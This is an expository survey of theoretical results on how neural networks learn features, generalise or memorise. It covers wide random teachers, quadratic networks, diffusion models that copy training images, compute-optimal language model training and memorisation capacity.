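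Here φ̂(v) is the average product of the target and a hidden unit's response when their overlap is v, and h gives the corresponding average for two hidden units. The number of samples does not appear in this formula, and it enters the equations for a and v only through the factor n/(md), which multiplies the speed of training. A learner with access to the whole data distribution would follow the same path to the same endpoint, with no gap between training and test error at any time.

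Single-pass training, which uses each sample once, has the same property for a different reason. Each sample is new to the network, so the error on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test error. Overfitting, and the growth in output weights that comes with it, occurs only if the network reuses samples. Without reuse, however, some directions take many more samples to learn, as with y = z³ − 3z.

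A network can lose what it has learned even when every training step uses fresh data. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, analyse single-pass training with a new batch of n samples at each step. They keep n/d fixed and take m to infinity afterwards. This reduces the dynamics to two equations, one for the overlap v and one for the output weight a. The overlap quickly reaches a curve on which it is in balance with a, and the pair then drifts slowly along that curve. Depending on the target, the drift leads towards full alignment or back towards none.

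The direction of the drift depends on the target's main nonlinear term. In their equations, the output weight a grows and the alignment v shrinks when v is small and the quadratic part of the target has the opposite sign to that of the activation function. All the output weights start at the same positive value, so the network cannot reproduce such a term, but it can reduce its error by approaching a purely linear function, with large output weights and little alignment. A larger initial output weight reduces the effect. The outcome resembles Montanari and Urbani's third stage, but no sample is used twice, so a loss of learned features is not by itself evidence that a network has memorised its training data.

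## Trained networks as wide as the input

If the width of a fully trained network grows in proportion to the input dimension d, its number of parameters p grows as d². A training set whose size n is proportional to d therefore leaves the network heavily overparameterised, and n stays proportional to p only if it also grows as d².

Most results for trained networks as wide as the input use a teacher that is also a wide network, with random weights. The targets in the previous section depended on a few directions of the input, which a network can often find when n is proportional to d. A teacher with 500 random hidden units depends on 500 directions, each contributing on average about 0.2% of the output variance.

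### A linear model is enough when n is proportional to d

Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, asked how well any method could learn a teacher that is a deep network with random weights, when the number of samples, the input dimension and the widths of all layers grow in proportion. They derived a formula for the Bayes-optimal error. Ridge regression on the raw inputs reaches this error if the penalty has the right strength, and so does kernel regression. With this many samples, no method can learn more than a linear approximation of the teacher. If the labels are only the sign of the teacher's output, logistic regression comes close to the lowest possible error but does not reach it.

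Cui and colleagues used the replica method. Let Z be the probability that a student assigns to the training labels, averaged over all possible settings of its weights. The test error follows from the average of log Z over random training sets, which is hard to calculate. The average of Zˢ is easier to calculate when s is a whole number, because Zˢ then describes s copies, or replicas, of the student that share one training set. Physicists find a formula for whole numbers s, extend it to fractions, and let s shrink to zero, where (Zˢ − 1)/s approaches log Z. The extension is not guaranteed in general to be valid, although mathematicians have since proved many replica predictions.

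The reduction to a linear model extends the Gaussian equivalence of random-feature models to trained weights. The proofs for random features require a first layer that is independent of the training data. The Bayesian setting avoids this requirement. The posterior is the distribution of the weights given the training data, and the teacher can be treated as another draw from it. A student drawn from the posterior therefore has weights with the same statistics as the teacher's, which are random Gaussian numbers.

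Cui and colleagues also conjectured that when n is proportional to d, there are too few samples for any student unit to align with a teacher unit, so all overlaps stay near 1/√d. The nonlinear parts of the student and the teacher are then unrelated, and the teacher's nonlinear part acts as label noise.

Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues proved the formula in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025). They replace one hidden layer at a time with a linear layer and some extra noise, until only a linear model is left, and show that each replacement hardly changes how much information the training data contain about the teacher. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian inputs, Gaussian teacher weights, and a student that is given the architecture and the noise level. The activation function must be smooth and odd with bounded derivatives, which allows tanh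 but excludes ReLU.

The proof also applies beyond the proportional regime, because its error bound vanishes whenever n is much smaller than d^1.5 (about 32,000 at d = 1,000).

For example, if a teacher has one hidden layer, almost no label noise, and the S-shaped activation erf(2z), the linear part of its output has variance 0.57 and the nonlinear part 0.13. Learning this teacher is equivalent to linear regression with signal strength 0.57 and noise variance 0.13. Always predicting zero gives an error of 0.70. With the best ridge penalty, the formula gives an error of 0.35 at n = d and 0.15 at n = 10d. The error cannot fall below 0.13 while n stays far below d^1.5. A second hidden layer of the same kind reduces the linear share of the variance from 81% to 68%, so less of the target is learnable.

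### What training does to the kernel

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, worked out how training changes the hidden layers when n is proportional to m. They studied networks with the identity as activation function. These networks can represent only linear functions, but learning is still nonlinear because the output depends on products of weights. The results are exact for any inputs and labels as n, d and m grow in proportion.

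They consider weights drawn at random from those that fit every training label, with a preference for small ones, and average over the layers one by one, starting from the output. For a network with one output, each average multiplies the kernel of the layer below by a single number u. With one hidden layer and weights of typical size one, this number satisfies

$$u^2=\Bigl(1-\frac nm\Bigr)u+\frac nm\,r,$$

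where r measures how large the labels are compared with the outputs of an untrained network. When m is far larger than n, u = 1 and the network acts as the fixed kernel method of the infinite-width limit. When n = m, u = √r, so labels with r = 4 double the kernel.

In kernel regression, multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as changing the ridge penalty. Training thus adjusts the strength of the regularisation to the data but does not change which inputs the predictor treats as similar. Li and Sompolinsky used a heuristic argument to extend the theory to ReLU networks, and its predictions agreed well with simulations of networks of modest depth.

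This weak form of feature learning may be specific to fully connected networks. Barbier and colleagues note that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, can learn more informative features in the same regime.

### Why d² samples make a difference

The output of a wide network is a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. At d = 1,000, a general linear function has 1,000 coefficients, a quadratic one about 500,000 and a cubic one about 167 million. Half a million samples are ample for the linear part and can determine much of the quadratic part, but they are far too few for the cubic part if each of its coefficients is a separate unknown.

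But in a teacher with 500 hidden units, the coefficients all come from the same 500,000 first-layer weights, so a student that recovers those weights obtains every part at once. Barbier and colleagues calculate when a Bayesian student does this, and find a threshold in n/d² that depends on the activation function, the noise and the teacher's output weights.

Below the threshold, the student learns the linear part completely and as much of the quadratic part as the data allow. To do so it only has to match one combination of the teacher's weights, the matrix

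$$\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,w_iw_i^{\mathsf T},$$

and its hidden units have no overlap with the individual vectors w_i. The error is the same whether the teacher's first-layer weights are Gaussian or all plus or minus one, so Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase. The student already predicts better than kernel ridge regression if the activation has a quadratic part. An odd activation such as tanh has none, and the error then stays flat until the threshold and drops suddenly.

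### Specialisation

Above the threshold, the student's hidden units align with individual teacher units. The labels depend on teacher unit i in proportion to the size of its output weight a_i, so the student recovers units with large output weights first.

In one case, the output weights took four values, ±0.45 and ±1.34, in equal proportions. The units with weights of ±1.34 specialised first, and with the activation tanh(2z) the rest followed at n/d² of about 5. The second transition reduced the error much less than the first. All units specialise together if their output weights are equal, whereas with Gaussian weights specialisation spreads gradually from the strongest units to weaker ones. The first transition also happens at a smaller n/d² when the output weights are unequal.

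With two hidden layers, the first has to begin specialising before the second can. The second layer's weights affect the student's agreement with the teacher almost entirely through terms that also contain the overlap between the student's and teacher's first-layer weights. The one exception is a term for the product of the two weight matrices, which the student can partly learn without learning either matrix. With Gaussian output weights, the second layer starts to specialise smoothly after the first does, at n/d² of about 2.8 in one computed example. With equal output weights, the student abruptly begins to learn the second layer and the product at the same time.

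For three or more hidden layers, the theory covers only activations with no linear or quadratic part. All layers then specialise at the same threshold, but the earlier layers always overlap more with the teacher. Deeper teachers also need more samples per layer.

Barbier and colleagues compared the trained network with random-feature models at d = 150 and m = 75, so the network had about 11,300 weights. The random-feature models had 33,750 trained weights, about three times as many, and a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation. The network still had lower test error with both ReLU and tanh(2z) activations, and its errors closely followed the theoretical curves.

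The network's weights came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to sample from the posterior. The sampler started close to the teacher's weights, so the test shows how much information the data contain about the teacher. Training from a random start might not find the teacher.

### What training finds from a random start

Barbier and colleagues also ran the sampler and Adam, a form of gradient descent, from random weights. When the teacher's output weights took one or a few values, both methods quickly reached a plateau associated with the universal phase. The number of steps they needed to leave it grew exponentially with d, even at sample sizes where the specialised solution is best. With first-layer weights restricted to plus or minus one, the sampler found the specialised solution only when it started from that solution.

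In the Adam runs, n was 5d² and m was d/2, which gives about ten samples per weight. A network of that size cannot fit random numerical labels exactly on so many samples. Yet the error of the network with tanh(2z) stayed close to that of the universal phase, where a network with an odd activation can learn only the linear part. So a network can have far too few weights to memorise its labels and still predict no better than a linear model for a very long time.

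ReLU networks trained with Adam plateaued at twice the universal error. The universal error is that of an average over many networks drawn from the plateau. An average over s such networks has (s + 1)/s times the universal error, so a single network has twice the universal error.

Widening the student had a similar effect to averaging. In runs with d = 200, n = 4d² and a teacher of 100 hidden units, a student of 500 units reached about the error predicted for an average of five networks, which is 1.2 times the universal error, compared with twice for a single network. The extra weights did not lead to specialisation.

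The sampler's result changed with two hidden layers. It got stuck in a state where only the first layer had specialised. Adam stopped earlier, at the universal error.

The difficulty may not extend to all teachers. Barbier and colleagues' tests were inconclusive for teachers with Gaussian output weights. In simulations with such teachers, Cui and colleagues found that gradient-trained networks reach a test error close to zero with a number of samples proportional to d², while ridge and kernel regression do worse. For the hard teachers, Barbier and colleagues left open in their earlier paper whether any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d can beat the universal error.

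### How secure the calculations are

The theorem of Camilli and colleagues settles the case where n is much smaller than d^1.5, for the teachers it covers. The results on specialisation have not been proved. They rest on the replica method, the Gaussian hypothesis about network outputs, and a simplified distribution for certain matrices built from the weights.

Barbier and colleagues conjecture, with a partial proof, that their formulas are exact for one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part. They are also confident about the formulas for three or more layers. In other cases they neither claim exactness nor rule it out.

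One of these uncertain cases, a purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, has a rigorous solution, and specialisation is impossible there. But the replica equations seem to predict some specialisation when m is less than about d. Their average log Z differs from the correct value by at most about 1%, and the discrepancy could be a numerical error.

The group also tested the assumption of Gaussian inputs. They shrank images of handwritten digits to 12 by 12 pixels and labelled them with a random teacher. The theory, using Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, predicted the Bayes-optimal error well except at small n/d². They suggest that a few directions of unusually large variance in the images explain the mismatch.

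### An exact theory for quadratic networks

*The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem for networks that minimise the ordinary training loss with a ridge penalty. The student network has at least as many hidden units as inputs, a quadratic activation, and output weights fixed at one. The teacher has the same form with td hidden units, where d is the input dimension and t is a fixed ratio. The inputs are Gaussian, and the number of training samples n is proportional to d².

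A quadratic network depends on its first-layer weights W, an m × d matrix, only through the d × d matrix S = WᵀW/√(md). With the mean subtracted, its output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\bigl(x^{\mathsf T}Sx-\operatorname{tr}S\bigr).$$

The output is linear in S, so the training problem becomes convex. Any S without negative eigenvalues is possible when m is at least d. The ridge penalty also simplifies, because the squared size of the weights is √(md) times the sum of the eigenvalues of S.

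A penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues of S sets many of them exactly to zero, and the function needs only as many hidden units as there are nonzero eigenvalues. Ridge regularisation of the weights (weight decay) therefore favours solutions that a narrow network could represent. Ordinary kernel ridge regression on the products of pairs of inputs would instead penalise the squared entries of S, and would not favour narrow solutions in this way.

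The width m affects this problem only through the penalty. If λ falls in proportion to 1/√m, networks with m = d and m = 100d have the same best S and the same test error, even though at d = 1,000 the first has a million weights and the second a hundred million. Earlier work shows that there are no poor local minima when m is at least d, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in one. In simulations at d = 300, gradient descent closely matched the predicted errors.

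### Thresholds that depend on the target

Erba and colleagues use the theorem to find how many samples a network can fit exactly. Their derivation lets λ tend to zero by a heuristic step, because the theorem itself requires a positive penalty. At vanishing noise, the interpolation threshold for a target with t below 1 is

$$\frac{n}{d^2}=\frac{1+2t-t^2}{4},$$

and for wider targets it is 1/2. For random labels it is 1/4. None of these values depends on the width of the student.

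Counting directions gives the same formula. At t = 0.2, the correct S has 0.2d positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero. About 0.18d² entries of S involve the target's own directions and can increase or decrease freely. The remaining 0.32d² entries can change only in ways that create no negative eigenvalues, so they count as half, or 0.16d². The total is 0.34d². With random labels there is no target subspace, so all d²/2 entries count as half, which gives 0.25d².

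When the labels are noisy, a peak in test error develops at the interpolation threshold as λ tends to zero, much like the peak in linear regression. Without noise there is no such peak, and the solution with the smallest weights can equal the target exactly well before the threshold. At d = 1,000, the formulas of Erba and colleagues give these approximate sample counts:

| Hidden units in the target | Exact recovery, no noise | Interpolation threshold, vanishing noise |
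|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92,000 | 274,000 |
| 200 | 256,000 | 340,000 |
| 500 | 422,000 | 438,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The student can fit up to 250,000 random labels, so it could still fit them with 92,000 samples. Many settings of the weights other than the right one also fit the 92,000 correct labels perfectly, but the preference for small weights selects the right one, and the student learns the 50-dimensional subspace on which the target depends. This is feature learning without specialisation, since individual teacher units cannot be recovered from quadratic outputs when many different sets of weight vectors give the same S.

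### Do comparable counts force a network to adapt?

One argument is that as the number of samples approaches the number of weights, a network should run out of ways to fit its data without learning the task. Its premises are that a network with far more weights than samples can fit the labels without learning new features, and that a network with far more samples than weights cannot fit noise.

The first premise is well supported. As Li and Sompolinsky point out, the output weights alone can fit the training labels only while n is at most m. Beyond that, an exact fit requires changes in the hidden layers, but these can be small and unrelated to the target's features. In the tangent model, tiny shifts in the hidden weights can fit up to about md labels. A network with d = 1,000 and m = 500 therefore needs some change in its hidden weights to fit more than 500 samples exactly, but it doesn't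 need substantial feature learning until around 500,000. With n proportional to d, even a Bayes-optimal student of a random wide teacher does no better than a linear model.

Excess weights also do not prevent feature learning. Barbier and colleagues acknowledge that even an infinitely wide network can learn features if its output is scaled by 1/m, and they describe such networks as kernel methods whose kernel depends on the data. The quadratic network with a hundred million weights also learns features, since it recovers the 50-unit target from 92,000 samples, with more than a thousand weights per sample.

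The second premise is true of exact fits to random numerical labels, but a network that cannot fit noise exactly may still fit much of it, as least squares does when n is slightly above d. A network can also avoid fitting noise and still fail to learn the features, as in the Adam runs with ten samples per weight.

The conclusion also has to account for the peak in test error, which occurs with both fixed and trained features. Linear regression and random-feature models with a vanishing penalty have fixed features and generalise worst when n is close to p. Quadratic networks train all their hidden weights, but their test error still peaks at their interpolation threshold when the labels are noisy.

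Barbier and colleagues have a good answer to this last objection. Their student averages over the whole posterior and knows the noise level, so more data can never increase its average error, and there is no peak. They also claim only that a network must adapt to perform well. For a random wide teacher with a smooth odd activation, adapting brings no benefit over a linear model while n is far below d^1.5. When n is proportional to d² and above the threshold, a student that has not specialised predicts worse than the data allow. In this setting, specialisation becomes worthwhile when the number of samples is comparable to the number of weights, but having that many samples does not ensure that training will achieve it.

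Their student also has the same number of weights as the teacher, so their main calculations cannot separate the effects of student size and teacher size. In quadratic networks the student and teacher can differ in size, and the thresholds depend on the teacher's size rather than the student's. When the teacher is much narrower than the input, exact recovery takes at most about three samples per teacher weight, however many weights the student has.

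## Generative models: copying examples or learning the distribution

A generative model is trained on inputs alone, such as images without labels, to produce new samples from the distribution those inputs came from. Fitting the training set exactly can be harmless when predicting labels, but it is riskier for a generative model, because one that completely minimises its training error will usually reproduce its training examples.

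### How exact fitting leads to copying

Diffusion models, a leading method for generating images, learn to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise σz to a clean image x at many noise levels σ, and adjusts a network, the denoiser, to recover x from y = x + σz with the smallest average squared error. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and takes small steps towards the denoiser's estimate of the clean image as the noise level falls.

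If training had access to the whole data distribution, the best estimate of x would be the average of all clean inputs that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. A denoiser that reached this optimum at every noise level would make the sampler draw from the true distribution. With only n training examples, the estimate that minimises the training error is an average over those examples:

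$$\hat x(y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}\,x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}}.$$

The weights in this average fall off very quickly with distance. If the inputs have 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates and the noise is three times as strong as the signal, the training example that produced y has almost all the weight, even among a million examples. The estimate therefore settles on a single training example long before the noise is gone, and the sampler outputs that example.

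Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that a diffusion model that exactly minimises the training loss avoids copying its training examples only if their number, n, grows exponentially with the input dimension, d. Practical models stop copying with far fewer examples, so something must keep them from reaching that minimum.

### Two denoisers trained on different faces

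Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how many training images real denoisers need before they stop copying them. They used reduced-size photographs from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, with duplicates removed. They trained pairs of denoisers on subsets with no image in common, ranging from 1 to 100,000 images in tenfold steps. The denoisers were U-Nets, a type of convolutional network common in image generation, and both members of a pair generated images from the same starting noise.

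With up to 100 training images, each denoiser produced near-copies of its own training images, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two denoisers produced almost the same face, which no longer resembled the images in either training set. At this size, training and test error were nearly identical at every noise level.

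The match between the two faces is stronger evidence of generalisation than equal training and test errors, because it shows that the learned function hardly depends on which images the network was trained on. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance between models, and note that this definition does not rule out bias, since two networks can agree because they make the same mistake.

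They also found that their denoisers share a bias towards patterns that oscillate along contours and across uniform regions, which suits photographs. When they trained denoisers on synthetic images for which other patterns are optimal, the networks still kept some of the oscillating patterns and removed noise less well than possible.

### Agreement without the main structure

In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt work out exactly what such agreement implies for a linear model. Their inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, u, where the variance is 1 + β. This direction represents the main latent factor in the data, such as the lighting in a set of portraits, and β is its strength. To generate a sample, the model multiplies the matrix square root of the sample covariance of its n training inputs by a random Gaussian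 vector z.

Copying, agreement and recovery are all measured by cosine similarity, ignoring its sign. Copying is the largest similarity between a generated sample and any training example. Agreement is the similarity between the outputs of two models trained on separate data and given the same z. Recovery is the similarity between the two models' directions of largest variance.

With one training example, every output is a multiple of it, so the copying measure is 1. With more examples, each output is a random mixture of them and resembles any single one less. If d is much larger than n, the measure is about 0.6 at n = 10 and 0.3 at n = 100, then falls roughly as √(2 log n/n). Copying therefore fades while n is still small compared with d, but the measure detects only copies of single examples. Without regularisation, every output remains a mixture of training examples until n reaches d.

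Agreement depends on the eigenvalues s of the sample covariance matrix, which spread out around 1 as they do in linear regression. When n and d are both large, it equals

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}\sqrt{s}\,\bigr)^2,$$

where the average runs over all d eigenvalues. As n/d grows, the eigenvalues close in on 1 and agreement rises smoothly towards 1.

Recovery is zero until n/d reaches 1/β², and above that threshold it equals

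$$\frac{\beta^2\,n/d-1}{\beta\,(1+\beta\,n/d)}.$$

With d = 1,000, the threshold is about 63 samples for a strong direction with β = 4 and 4,000 samples for a weak one with β = 0.5. The formulas give these values:

| n, with d = 1,000 | Agreement | Recovery, β = 4 | Recovery, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.06 | just above 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0 |
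| 8,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

At n = 4,000 and β = 0.5, two independently trained models give almost the same output for the same z, yet neither has recovered u. Their agreement barely depends on u, which is only one of 1,000 directions and contributes about 0.15% of the total variance. Sampling error hides u from the models. At n = 1,000, for example, the sample variance reaches about 4 in some directions where the true variance is 1, so a direction with a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out. When the direction is strong, the models begin to recover it while their outputs still hardly agree.

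Agreement and recovery also correspond to different distances between the learned and the true distribution. The Kullback-Leibler divergence per dimension is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and Maillard and Goldt prove upper and lower bounds on it that depend only on agreement. This divergence averages over all directions, so any single direction hardly affects it. Recovery determines how quickly the largest discrepancy along any one direction shrinks once the models have largely found u.

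The link between agreement and the Kullback-Leibler divergence can fail for non-Gaussian distributions. For example, if the data form several clusters and both models learn only the same few, their outputs agree even though both miss the rest.

The variances of real images follow a power law, with a few coarse patterns varying far more than fine detail. Any two models quickly learn these coarse patterns, so recovery is high from the start and has no visible threshold. Maillard and Goldt therefore split each image into spatial frequencies, rescale the frequencies to equal variance, and compare the main direction of what remains. This adjusted measure rises sharply at a certain sample size when they fit linear models to CelebA portraits and to patches of ImageNet photographs.

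As a control, they randomly shifted the phase of every frequency in the portraits, which removes the correlations between frequencies but keeps the power law. The adjusted measure then stayed near zero, while agreement and ordinary recovery did not change. So two models can agree just as well on images that have lost most of their recognisable structure.

They also trained U-Net diffusion models on separate subsets of CelebA and reproduced the change from copying to agreement. The adjusted measure had a sharp transition both in their own generated images and in those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. These tests support the distinction between agreement and recovery, but not the formula for the threshold. In the linear fits, the relevant ratio was n to the image width in pixels, not n/d. Real images also have no known u to check the result against.

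### Exact results for nonlinear denoisers

A linear model has too little capacity to show how an overparameterised network copies training examples. George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, analyse a random-feature denoiser with m hidden units and d outputs, one for each coordinate of the image, so p = md. The data are Gaussian, and n, d and m grow in proportion, so p grows as d². They derive exact formulas for the average training and test errors under a ridge penalty.

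The result depends on how many noisy versions of each example the training uses. With unlimited noisy versions and a low noise level, the denoiser generalises when m is far below n. When m is far above n, its training error is small and its test error large, because it is close to the copying solution. The change is gradual, but test error rises quickly around m = n.

This crossover occurs when the number of trained weights, p, equals nd, the number of coordinates in the whole training set. An attacker can reconstruct inputs from the weights of a random-feature model above the same scale. Having more weights than training examples is therefore not enough to make the denoiser copy. With d = 1,000 and n = 3,000, the crossover is at 3 million weights. A denoiser with 1,000 hidden units has 1 million, over 300 per example, and is still on the generalising side.

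With a single noisy version of each example, training is an ordinary regression problem with double descent, and test error peaks at m = n. At low noise levels, test error is at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited noisy versions, and George and colleagues find no sign of copying. A denoiser trained on single noisy versions matches the training data at only one point near each example, and a sampler is very unlikely to pass through that point. When many noisy versions surround each example, a denoiser that fits them all pulls any nearby sampler towards the example.

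Increasing the number of noisy versions lowers the test error when m is below n and increases copying when m is above n. In practice, this number grows with training time because each pass over the data usually adds fresh noise.

George and colleagues tested the theory by starting the sampler from training examples with a little noise added. With 50 noisy versions per example and m above n, the sampler often returned to the original example, and with n above m it never did. Because the runs started near training examples, they show whether the sampler can move away from one, but not how often it would reach one from pure noise.

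The same trends appeared in U-Nets trained on small pictures of digits and clothing, with images generated in the normal way. Copying increased as n/p fell, and in overparameterised networks it also increased with the number of noisy versions.

### Learning first and copying later

Bonnaire and colleagues follow the same random-feature denoiser through training by gradient descent, with unlimited noisy versions. The model is linear in its trained weights, so the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix determine how fast it learns. When m is far above n and n far above d, two groups of eigenvalues matter:

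- A group of d large eigenvalues does not depend on n. Along these directions, the denoiser learns the part of the solution that holds for the whole distribution, and training and test error fall together.
- A group of n smaller eigenvalues, all close to a constant times m/n, belongs to the individual training examples. Along these directions, training error falls and test error rises.

In the paper's units, the time to learn along an eigenvector is proportional to m/d divided by the eigenvalue. The first group has eigenvalues of order m/d, so learning takes time of order one. The second group has eigenvalues of order m/n, so learning takes time of order (m/d)/(m/n) = n/d. The delay before copying therefore grows in proportion to the number of samples n and does not depend on the width m.

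This is because each of the n training examples contributes only 1/n of the average training error, so its individual details influence training less as n grows. Two-layer networks that predict labels can have a similar delay before they overfit, but their delay grows with the network's width.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested the prediction on greyscale CelebA portraits of 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 1,024. They trained U-Nets with 1, 4 and 16 million weights on 128 to 32,768 images. At intervals, they generated 10,000 images from each network and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

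In a network with 4 million weights, the quality of generated images levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. The share of copies stayed at zero until about 300 steps per training image, then rose. Copying began at about 310,000 steps for 1,024 images and about 2.5 million for 8,192. Training and test error began to diverge somewhat earlier, so a network overfits before its outputs become recognisable copies. With 32,768 images, the two errors were still close after 11 million steps.

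With roughly 330 training images, the network starts to copy them just as the quality of its output levels off. With fewer, copying starts earlier than that, so no stopping time gives both good quality and original images. With more, there is a safe period to stop between the two, and it grows in proportion to n, the number of training images.

Doubling the width of every layer, which quadrupled p, halved both the time a network took to learn and the time before it began copying. The minimum number of images for a safe period therefore stayed about the same across the three sizes. Bonnaire and colleagues caution that a much wider range of sizes would be needed to establish how this minimum depends on p.

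The minimum number of images needed to avoid copying also rose when training ran for three or eight times as long as quality needed to level off. By the rule of 300n steps, it would be about 1,000 and 2,700 images respectively. The change that Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw at around 1,000 images probably also depends on their training time, and is not a fixed property of portraits.

Bonnaire and colleagues expect that, as training continues indefinitely, this minimum will level off at a size beyond which the network lacks the capacity to copy its training examples. This happens at n = m in the random-feature model, but the value for U-Nets is unknown.

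The size of the training set, n, affects when copying begins even if the network sees each image equally often. Training with a fixed number of images per step cannot separate the effects of set size and repetition, because at 512 images per step, 300n steps use every image about 154,000 times, regardless of n. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore trained networks on 128 to 512 images and used all of them in every step. Each image then appeared exactly once per step, but the number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to n. In a larger set, each image therefore needs more repetitions before the network copies it.

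The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent, but most practical diffusion models are trained with Adam. When Bonnaire and colleagues used Adam, the model took much less time both to generate good samples and to start copying, but the time before copying began still grew in proportion to n. The same was true of a small network trained on two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions, including when they specified which cluster to generate from.

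### Hidden units that store images

In the random-feature model, only the output weights can hold information about the training images. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer ReLU denoiser with both layers trained. They prove that if the number of hidden units m is at least the number of training images n, the training error has a local minimum at which each image is stored in the weights of its own hidden unit, up to a scaling factor and a small correction, and the remaining units have zero weights. Under this condition, the two layers together have at least 2 × n × d weights, so here too the network has enough weights to store every coordinate of every image.

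The theorem covers a single noise level and requires every pair of training images to have a negative inner product. At most d + 1 images can meet this condition, so the proof does not cover larger training sets. It also shows that the copying solution exists, but not that training will find it. In experiments, though, training on five CelebA portraits produced hidden units whose weights looked like the five faces. After training on 10,000 portraits, the weights instead reflected general statistics of the images.

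A network's hidden layer can therefore change substantially without the network learning anything useful for new data. With five training portraits, the hidden weights changed a great deal, but only to store those portraits.

Zhang and colleagues also consider unbalanced data, in which some groups of similar images are much larger than others. The network can then store individual images from small groups while learning the general statistics of large ones. Because the same model may copy a rare image but generate new images of a common type, the overall ratio of n to p or d does not determine whether it will copy a particular image.

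## How far practical networks match the theory

The exact results apply to networks whose samples, input dimensions and weights are easy to count. These are harder to count for a large language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Barbier and colleagues nonetheless write that language models and image generators "do operate near interpolation". They reason that compute-optimal training increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion, which keeps n/p fixed, as in their theory.

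### Compute-optimal training

Compute-optimal training aims for the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. One of their three methods fitted it with

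$$L=E+\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}},$$

where n is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable.

Training takes about 6pn arithmetic operations, so a larger model must see fewer tokens for the same amount of computation. The loss is then lowest when αA/p^α = βB/n^β. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters, n/p, is (B/A)^(1/α) regardless of the amount of computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85A when both exponents are 0.35. Hoffmann and colleagues got fairly similar results from three methods, estimating that the best number of parameters grows by a factor of 2.9 to 3.2 when computation increases tenfold.

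"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its scaling rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which had used the same amount of computation to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

This derivation does not involve memorisation. The text collection was also larger than any run needed, so the training loss was an unbiased estimate of the test loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out. There was no generalisation gap at any value of n/p, as in single-pass training of two-layer networks.

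*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter may differ for other architectures, optimisers and data. Most developers now go far beyond it. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 published base models. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for ordinary models with under 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

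Developers accept the extra cost of training a small model on more tokens because it is cheaper to run, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), the loss of a model with 150 million parameters was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter.

### From parameter counts to capacity

Even a correct value of n/p does not determine how close a deep network is to its interpolation threshold. The random-label test of Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave early evidence of how large such networks' capacity can be. According to the blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, the networks could memorise random labels even for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and even with regularisation.

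In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error in deep networks rose and then fell as they enlarged the model or trained it for longer. In some cases, quadrupling the training set increased test error. They proposed comparing n with the largest number of samples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. This number depends on the labels and the training time as well as on p.

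Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity in bits, which lets us compare models and datasets directly. They trained small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704 bits.

A model that gives the correct tokens a higher probability than chance can be used to encode the sequence in fewer bits. Random tokens follow no rule that the model could generalise from, so the total saving over the training set is the amount it has memorised. Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set until this total stopped growing, and took the plateau as the model's capacity.

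The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision increased storage by only 9%. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or 2.3 million random tokens, which is about one token for every three parameters.

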